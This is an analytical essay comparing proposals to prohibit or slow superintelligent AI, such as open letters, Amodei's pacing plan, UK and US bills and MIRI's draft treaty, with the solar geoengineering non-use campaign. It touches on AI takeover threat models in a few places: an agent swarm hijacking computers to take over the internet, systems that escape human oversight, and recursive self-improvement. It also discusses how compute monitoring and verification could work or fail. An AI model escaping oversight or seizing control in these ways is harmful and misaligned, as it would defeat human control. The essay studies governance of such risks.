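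The conditions for lifting the prohibition troubled Ball more than the prohibition itself. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, just as abolitionists rejected slavery outright. He worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing safety research would continue under such a rule. Researchers learn how to control advanced systems partly by building and testing them, so a strict rule might block the work that could satisfy it. Wieners and colleagues make the same complaint about banning outdoor experiments with solar geoengineering.

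Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed its drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. He also recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. He saw this as a reason to ask for public consent.

Ball's phrase is also stricter than the statement, whose signatories ask for scientific consensus and strong public support, not proof. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other technologies. But the signatories do not say how many scientists make a consensus or which fields count. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that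 they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less for ever. Biologists agreed within about a year on terms for resuming recombinant DNA experiments, which suggests that the scientific condition can be met. But they did not also need strong public support, and they already knew how to do the experiments they were judging.

Krishnan has also said that he does not expect AGI soon, let alone superintelligence, which could make a prohibition pointless. But Mowshowitz argues that if superintelligence is many years away, a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect anyone for years, so people who expect a long wait have little to fear from it. That seems right as long as regulators enforce only the narrow definition. A company might reasonably fear a vague definition, which could cover ordinary research long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

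Researchers' opinions gave sceptics some support at the time. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question covered only that approach, and by July 2026 employees of the leading companies were writing that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research.

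The remaining objection is that slowing AI would mean losing some of its benefits. Ng raised it against the 2023 letter, citing uses of AI in education, health care and food. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also makes this objection, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of the prohibition reply that narrower tools could provide many of these benefits.

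Even so, delay could do great harm. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, at the extreme, that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and that a prohibition delayed it by a year. With a world population of about eight billion, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. People who share the campaigners' estimates of the danger would readily accept that trade, unlike those who think the risk is tiny or that a delay would not reduce it.

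### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day and later reached 1,386. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case it became necessary.

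The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each participant gains by defecting whatever the others do. The signatories therefore asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace.

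The signatories of the new letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they did not have to agree on how near or how severe the danger was. The letter also reverses the order of the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted the companies to stop first and build the safeguards during the pause. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence and signed the new letter, warned in a comment that only an international effort would work and that a badly implemented one could make things worse.

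Amodei went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

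His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.
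2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree, so it would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed limits on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. This makes his third step harder, because he is asking China to join a slowdown that preserves an American advantage. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*,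 quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to independent testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet set safety standards before advancing further. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make them wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own.

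In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Why prohibitionists want more than a slowdown

Supporters of a prohibition welcomed Amodei's concern but not his remedy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Sanders said a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and that Casar answered the November essay by promoting their bill to ban superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and responds, "You need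 to stop the car!" After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

This argument depends less on the speed of AI development than on whether developers can recognize danger in time to stop. If they can, slowing down helps. Amodei assumes that testing and evaluators will show developers when a model is becoming dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, disagree. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might become capable of, so approving models one at a time could turn into "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Better testing methods could answer this criticism, but until they exist, it counts against relying on case-by-case approval.

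Häggström also objects that the waits add up to too little time. If six more generations of models were enough to reach the point of no return, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of very wide ranges, and the group that produced them wants stronger measures. Amodei's plan also includes other restraints, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. But two to five months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

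Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a domestic slowdown could not last long enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. He shares some of Amodei's fear of falling behind, and disagrees with him mainly about what to try first and how long it will take to make AI safe.

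Häggström wants companies to stop even if their competitors do not. Other critics of the industry disagree, including Alexander, who had defended the 2025 statement but wrote an essay against stopping unilaterally. Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin wrote replies to it. A person can therefore support a law that binds everyone and still think that one company stopping alone would achieve little.

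Some of the criticism is about trust. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that passing such legislation would be one of his priorities.

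In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low to justify this acceleration.

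### Fear as publicity, debate as approval

Critics of both campaigns suspect that opposing a technology can promote it. In the AI debate, the AI Now Institute calls this a "Streisand effect", after the way trying to hide something draws attention to it. Companies raise money partly by claiming that immensely powerful AI is close, and people who warn that it could end humanity repeat the claim about its power. The institute adds that such warnings feed the idea of an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

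Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). He said that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but the AI Now Institute's argument could still hold, because even an honest warning could attract investors. The institute does not measure how much money such warnings have brought in.

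In the debate on solar geoengineering, the corresponding worry is that discussing the technology makes it respectable. The campaigners accuse researchers and expert panels of this, and call it normalisation. The same charge could apply to the campaigners, since to get a non-use agreement they must persuade governments to spend years negotiating about a technology that few had considered. They could answer that negotiating an agreement not to use a technology is different from assessing whether to use it. But once talks begin, other governments can propose weaker terms, and at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 the campaigners' allies had to help block a resolution they thought too permissive.

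The table matches the objections to the AI documents with those to the non-use agreement.

| Objection | Who makes it about AI | Who makes it about solar geoengineering | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful actors stop while others go ahead | Bernoff, Spinellis | Wieners and colleagues | Yes |
| A ban blocks research that could show whether the technology is safe | Ball | Wieners and colleagues | Yes |
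| Campaigners speak for people they have not consulted | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors, who include academics in the charge | McLaren, Wieners and colleagues | Yes |
| The world loses something valuable | Ng, Amodei: cures and economic growth | Wieners and colleagues: protection from warming | Partly |
| The terms are too vague | Mitchell, Ball | Just Security, about a moratorium on deployment | Partly |
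| A temporary stop becomes permanent | A reader of Mowshowitz | Critics who cite the whaling pause | Partly |
| Opposition promotes the technology | AI Now Institute: fear advertises it | Nobody cited here; it follows from the campaigners' own idea of normalisation | Mirror image |
| Enforcement would concentrate power dangerously | Ball, Krishnan | None; campaigners say that deployment would need an unusually powerful world body | AI only |
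| Campaigners neglect present harms | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors | None | AI only |
| The goal is too far off to matter | Krishnan | None; critics who call deployment premature still want research | AI only |
| The demand is too weak | Yudkowsky, about the 2023 letter | None | AI only |
| Without research, a government in an emergency would decide in ignorance | None | Wieners and colleagues | Geoengineering only |

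## What each proposal would forbid, and whom it would bind

Ball and Mitchell both objected that the AI campaigners' terms were too vague to apply. The clearest way to judge that objection is to ask which particular projects each document would stop. The 2022 non-use letter lists activities to be forbidden, such as outdoor experiments. The organisers of the 2023 letter asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories of the 2025 statement demanded the prevention of an outcome, superintelligence, and left governments to work out which activities would lead to it, as the drafters of two bills had to do in September 2026.

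### A climate model, a balloon and a patent

None of the five commitments in *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* would forbid a scientist from simulating stratospheric aerosol injection to see what it would do to the Indian monsoon. Public funding is less certain, because governments would stop their agencies from funding the "development of technologies". A study of the damage to the monsoon is hardly development, but a study of which latitudes and doses would spare the monsoon might be, even if both used the same model. A cautious agency might refuse to fund either study, though a private foundation could still do so. The scientist could publish the results, but governments in the agreement would have to object if the IPCC used them to present solar geoengineering as an established policy option.

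Harvard's planned balloon release of a few kilograms of calcium carbonate would have been illegal in any member country, because the commitment to ban outdoor experiments has no minimum size. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered the test flight that the team cancelled in Sweden, since the balloon would have released nothing. That would depend on whether a balloon platform is itself a solar geoengineering technology. Each government would ban experiments only in "areas under their jurisdiction", so a researcher could still go abroad and use private funding, though public funding would be harder to use there.

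Read literally, none of the five commitments obliges a government to stop a company like Make Sunsets, which releases particles for paying customers. The company is selling a service rather than running an experiment, and the commitment against deployment applies only to governments themselves. Governments that negotiated a treaty would presumably close this gap, and Mexico's announcement of a ban after the company's releases there suggests that they would want to.

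The third case is an engineer who designs a way to fit aerosol tanks to existing aircraft and applies for a patent. The letter includes this example, and member governments would refuse the patent. The invention would still be legal, but its owner would have no patent right to stop others from copying it and would lose much of the profit. That would matter most to a firm like Stardust Solutions, which hopes to license its particle to governments. The firm could still seek patents in countries outside the agreement or keep its recipe secret. If it kept the recipe secret, outsiders would learn less about the particle than they would from a patent. An engineer could also describe the same aircraft as a high-altitude platform for sampling air, and the examiner might then have no reason to refuse.

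Restrictions that leave room for research would lead to different results. The Climate Overshoot Commission's moratorium would apply only to activities that risk "significant transboundary harm", as Horton explains on SRM360. The balloon's few kilograms of chalk-like powder could not cause such harm, so it could fly under supervision. The moratorium would not affect the model or the patent. For larger experiments, someone would have to estimate the harm in advance. The non-use campaigners would avoid that problem by banning every outdoor experiment, including harmless ones.

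### Turning an outcome into offences

Prosecutors cannot wait until a superintelligence exists to charge someone with developing it, so the British and American bills also restrict the steps their drafters expect to lead to one.

ControlAI wrote the British text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the draft before Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which is nearly word for word the same as the draft's. The draft lists the human authorities in that definition as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Sobel had earlier supported an amendment with a different test. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined superintelligence as systems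 that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability", and a system would have had to be capable of all three to count.

Most of the new bill's practical effect would come from its treatment of "precursors" to superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft text, distinguishes resources, skills and accelerants:

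- Resources are measurable inputs, and the home secretary would have to list compute as one. Suppliers of AI computing capacity could have to keep a register of their customers and what they use it for. The draft sets no limit on how much compute a developer may use.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data.
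- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research, and intentionally pursuing it would be a crime.

Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally developing superintelligence, or by doing something that recklessly risks it. Anything designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A security company that trained a model to break into networks on its own, so that it could find weaknesses before criminals did, could be committing the main offence, and its good intentions would not be a defence. The draft would reach well beyond systems that anyone would call superintelligent today, although Miotti's claim that a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI development alone is probably true for most software.

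Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which would stop a company from releasing a model with its most dangerous abilities switched off. The bill would also temporarily pause other advanced AI. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules and the pause had ended, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute these other models, and approval before deploying them.

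The American bill relies partly on the size of a training run, which officials can measure in advance but which matters less for safety than what the system can do. ControlAI's bill relies on those capabilities, which nobody knows until after at least some of the training.

### Three AI projects

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, though OpenAI has not published the figure. The 2023 pause would have covered the company's training run for six months if everyone accepted computation as the measure of power. The organisers proposed that measure only afterwards, in their answers to questions.

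The 2025 statement would forbid a training run only if the run amounted to developing superintelligence, but it includes no test for that. A company that has named superintelligence as its goal could say that a particular model was only a better office assistant. A regulator would have to decide whether to judge the company's ambitions, the size of the run or the abilities of the resulting model.

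The American bill would apply according to the size of the training run, and the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Under the British draft, size would be irrelevant and the court would consider the model's skills. If the new model turned out to be much better at hacking, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Breaking the rules on precautions would normally be enough to show this. General models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so a large training run could lead to the presumption even if the developer had not meant to improve the model's hacking.

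If a smaller company matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, the 2023 pause would not apply, because it covered only systems "more powerful than GPT-4". If the model were slightly better than GPT-4, the letter's wording would cover it, but a limit based on computation would not. The 2025 statement would not apply to a model so far from superintelligence. The training run would fall below the American bill's threshold, although the bill separately restricts systems that show dangerous capabilities.

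The British draft is surprisingly strict about improvements in a skill, which it treats as material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". That seems to compare the system with its own earlier state, not with the best models already on the market. A start-up that trained a model from scratch to match the hacking ability of a three-year-old product could therefore have made a material improvement without adding any new danger. A court might well acquit, because a reasonable developer would not expect superintelligence from such a model. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating the baseline for comparison.

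In the third project, a laboratory tries to improve an existing model's successor by letting the model propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and choose what to try next. Amodei says that AI systems were already helping to build their successors by the summer of 2026. The 2023 pause would not cover this work until it led to a training run above the limit, and the work might produce better methods that made such a run unnecessary. The 2025 statement does not mention automated research, though many of its signatories would regard it as the most direct route to superintelligence.

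Casar said the American bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted. He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors had mentioned neither in their one-page summary three weeks earlier.

ControlAI's draft is more detailed, and its rule on automated research covers the use of AI to design chips for AI. The rule applies only if the AI system shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. That exception could greatly weaken the rule, because the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four dangerous skills but does not repeat those words for automated research. An engineer who approved forty machine-written research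 plans in one morning, without reading them closely, might keep the laboratory within the law. The draft also defines an accelerant as an objective and then makes it a crime to engage in activities "falling within" it, an error that a parliamentary committee could easily correct.

| Project | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run larger than GPT-4's | Covered for six months | Unclear | Depends on skills such as hacking | Covered by size |
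| Cheaper run that only matches GPT-4 | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered by size; possibly by dangerous abilities |
| AI systems doing AI research | Not covered | Unclear | Covered unless a person approves each stage | Covered, according to Casar |

The table supports Ball's complaint about the statement, because the statement gives a definite answer only for the project furthest from superintelligence. The 2023 letter gives one in all three cases, but it does not cover the automated research that now most worries its signatories' successors. Neither bill has both a clear rule and wide coverage.

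### How a fixed threshold ages

The GPT-4 threshold quickly became outdated. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could promise that the pause would affect only a handful of organisations, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. A pause on the same terms would by then have stopped a large part of the industry from updating ordinary products. The organisers never faced this problem because they asked for only six months, but PauseAI does because its proposed halt has no end date.

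A fixed limit on computation stops less of what it was meant to stop as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. An ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 7 × 10²⁴ in 2024, already under a limit of 10²⁵, and less than 10²⁴ by 2026. A threshold that once separated the most capable systems from the rest would then miss some dangerous but efficient models, while still covering many large, harmless ones.

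Sanders and Casar would have the new secretary for AI adjust the number every year, but people who support annual adjustment can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Raising it would keep the rule aimed at the few largest developers as chips get cheaper. Lowering it, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, would keep the rule matched to the danger, but would bind more companies and universities each year, and eventually hobbyists. A secretary who disliked the pause could also raise the number until the rule covered nobody.

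ControlAI avoids the problem by not setting a number, but its test depends on experts' judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase. The non-use letter's definition has held up better than either approach. Releasing particles outdoors to test a method of cooling the planet will be as easy to describe in 2040 as it was in 2022, however the techniques improve. The campaigners could define their target this simply because solar geoengineering eventually has to happen in the sky, whereas every stage of building an AI model can take place on computers that also do other work.

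### Governments, laboratories or everyone

The non-use letter calls for an agreement among governments. A government that joined would restrain its own funding agencies, patent office and diplomats, and would have to pass laws to restrain private experimenters. The agreement would bind companies and scientists only through those laws, enforced in national courts. The letter proposes no penalty for governments that break the agreement.

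The 2023 letter reversed that order and addressed the laboratories first. Its recipients could have stopped work immediately, but the letter could not assure any of them that the others would stop too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did the same. Hassabis had set a similar condition for supporting a pause. An open letter to companies cannot meet that condition, so the 2023 letter probably needed to involve governments from the start.

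In practice, the demand in the 2025 statement applies to every government at once, since a ban in one country would leave the rest of the world free to continue. The bills would instead bind everyone within one country.

In Britain, the prohibition in ControlAI's draft "binds the Crown", so it would apply to government bodies as well as companies, and the draft has no exemption for military research. Miotti had assured readers that AI development for defence could continue. That is compatible with the draft as long as military systems avoid the four skills, which will be difficult for systems meant to attack enemy computers or design weapons. In the United States, the sponsors' summaries describe a ban on any "person or entity" building superintelligence but do not explain whether that includes the armed forces, which would matter a great deal to the Chinese government.

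ControlAI's draft British bill would apply to private companies even if their computers were elsewhere, because it counts an activity as British if much of the computing, engineering or management behind it happens in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so researchers who designed a model there and trained it in an American data center could still commit the offence. A foreign executive who directed work in Britain would be liable too. But work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so a company could avoid the law by moving its researchers. Britain would then have lost the laboratory without making the world much safer, unless other countries had passed similar laws. Balloon flights could also move abroad to avoid the non-use agreement, although much less money would go with them.

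All of the plans have difficulty with states that stay out. A government outside the non-use agreement could fund research, grant patents and eventually deploy, and its aerosols would spread over the members' territory too. The letter proposes no sanction against such a state and relies on the norm to discourage it. The AI bills call for pressure on states that stay out. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek an international agreement, which should include measures "to induce" other countries to join. Sanders and Casar mention export controls, and Miotti adds deterrence and the West's control of the supply of advanced chips.

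Campaigners on AI can also appeal to a state's self-interest, which is harder to do with solar geoengineering. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence nobody controlled would threaten even its own builders. A state that believed this would have a selfish reason not to build superintelligence, even if its rivals pursued it. A state that sprays aerosols, by contrast, may well get the cooling it wants. Sobel's argument would not deter a government that expects to keep control, which is probably the kind of government that would try to build superintelligence.

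ControlAI's drafters evidently expect that some states may stay out. Within six months of the bill becoming law, the home secretary would have to prepare plans for the appearance of a superintelligence, at home or abroad. The plans would cover how the armed forces and intelligence services would respond and how to keep the government running, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months. The Crown would also have to co-operate with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

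### Penalties, treaty duties and progress in 2026

Both bills carry penalties normally reserved for very serious crimes. Under the British draft, an individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion, and a court could add up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction. Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence.

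The draft would require ministers to set up one scheme that lets developers who had taken the required precautions report an accident without fear of prosecution, and another to protect whistleblowers. Employees could defend themselves by showing that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what the work would lead to, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer at a company whose stated goal is superintelligence would find that hard to show.

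The American bill has broadly similar penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting on their own, who break the law recklessly. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means it would have to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The new department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

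The bills differ more on diplomacy. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary "must seek to secure" an agreement for a worldwide ban. The minister would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting with other countries every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations, setting out the government's objectives in the first report. A minister could do all of this without enthusiasm, but Parliament would be able to see what had happened. The American bill would make it US policy to pursue agreements. The president conducts the negotiations, and Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill was introduced that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

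By December 2026 neither bill had become law. The British government refused to support Sobel's bill but did not rule out narrower measures aimed at national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published the day the bill was introduced. The American bill was still in committee in early November. Casar and Sanders said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won control of Congress. It also has support inside the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to an Associated Press report in the *Los Angeles Times*. Far fewer employees have endorsed the bill than signed the milder call for tools to slow AI down.

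### The law on solar geoengineering today

Few binding rules deal specifically with solar geoengineering. Horton writes that international law does not ban it, and the 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity is only an invitation. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, but Horton could not establish whether the government had ever put it into law. The clearest rules are American state bans, such as Tennessee's, which forbid outdoor interventions. They would stop a university or company from releasing a balloon within the state, but would not restrict computer models or patents. Horton expects the bans to have little practical effect, because their sponsors are mostly trying to stop spraying that is not happening. Still, penalties can be significant, and a researcher planning a small, careful experiment in such a state would face a stricter rule than any the academic campaigners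 have persuaded a government to adopt.

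## Whether a prohibition could be monitored and enforced

A government is more likely to keep a ban if it can check that others are keeping it too. Arms-control specialists call this verification, and neither the 2022 non-use letter nor the 2025 statement on superintelligence includes a plan for it. Someone who sprayed aerosols for years could not hide the spraying, though the research beforehand could escape notice. Training a frontier AI model also leaves large physical traces because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but better methods reduce those needs.

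### Watching the stratosphere

The programme in Smith and Wagner's logistics study would grow from about 11 flights a day in its first year to more than 160 a day in its fifteenth. Radar and satellites would detect such a fleet. Scientists could also detect the particles, since they have tracked stratospheric haze for decades using satellites that measure how much sunlight it blocks and lidar, which sends laser pulses upwards and records the reflections. These instruments detect haze from eruptions much smaller than Pinatubo's. An eruption that reaches the stratosphere is easy to see, so a persistent haze without one would need another explanation.

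Showing who was responsible could be harder. Winds carry particles around the globe within weeks, so a sample taken far from the source would not identify the country that released them. Investigators would need flight records, which are easy to collect for thousands of flights but harder to collect for one. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) cites interviews in which national security professionals worried about detection and attribution.

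Climate effects take longer to attribute to spraying. Global temperature varies by a tenth of a degree or more from year to year, enough to hide the cooling from the first few years of a gradual programme, and regional rainfall varies much more. A monsoon that normally fails one year in ten would fail at least twice in about 8% of five-year periods by chance alone. If it failed twice in the first five years of spraying, farmers would probably blame the spraying, and the government responsible could plausibly deny the link.

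This matters less for a ban on use, which spraying itself would violate, than for compensation and for the Climate Overshoot Commission's moratorium, which would apply only to activities that risk significant harm across borders.

The other commitments in the non-use agreement vary in how easily outsiders could check them. Patent offices publish what they grant, and many governments publish their research budgets. But satellites could not detect an experiment that released a few kilograms of powder, and a military might never announce one. High-altitude aircraft and aerosol science also have other uses, so a state could develop much of the capability without openly breaking its promise. The campaigners' plan depends on stopping development, which outsiders would find hardest to check.

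### Counting chips

Inspectors could monitor frontier training mainly by tracking the chips it uses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measure computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that draws 700 watts. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and its substations, power lines and waste heat show up in satellite images. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search might become quite difficult below 100.

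Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. However, China is developing its own supply chain, so counting at these companies would miss a growing number of chips.

The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, so inspectors would need to know how it is being used as well as where it is. They could measure a data center's power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work its operator had declared and compare the results. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much more data traffic between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent training but still let finished models run by allowing only slow connections between chips. Chips might eventually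 be able to report how they are used, but MIRI's researchers expect that a reliable version of this feature would take two to five years to develop.

Algorithms are much harder to monitor. A small team can invent a better training method and test it on ordinary computers, and the improvement makes every chip more useful. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. At the estimated yearly rate, an inspectorate that had to monitor every group of 16 chips one year would have to monitor groups of five the next year and two the year after to keep the same level of control. Before long it would have to monitor home computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

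Automated research makes monitoring harder still. In 2025 the researchers thought inspectors could largely ignore how people used finished models, because those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Now that AI systems help build their successors, inspectors would have to check what existing models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. The researchers had warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if capabilities kept advancing.

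### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the MIRI researchers published the full text of a proposed agreement, with fifteen articles and commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and maintain the detailed rules, and any council member could veto the body's decisions.

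Other countries could join the coalition, and those with enough leverage might gain a seat on the council. The rest could only recommend amendments for the council to approve. The non-use campaigners would reject this arrangement for solar geoengineering, since they want the most vulnerable nations to have a collective veto. The MIRI researchers accept the inequality because no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

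The main rules depend on the amount of computation in a training run:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer hands over code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

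The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold in the House version of the American bill and about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the limit. The researchers set it low because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms may improve despite the agreement. People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit and many were free to download, so the agreement would restrict further training of old models rather than try to recall them. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

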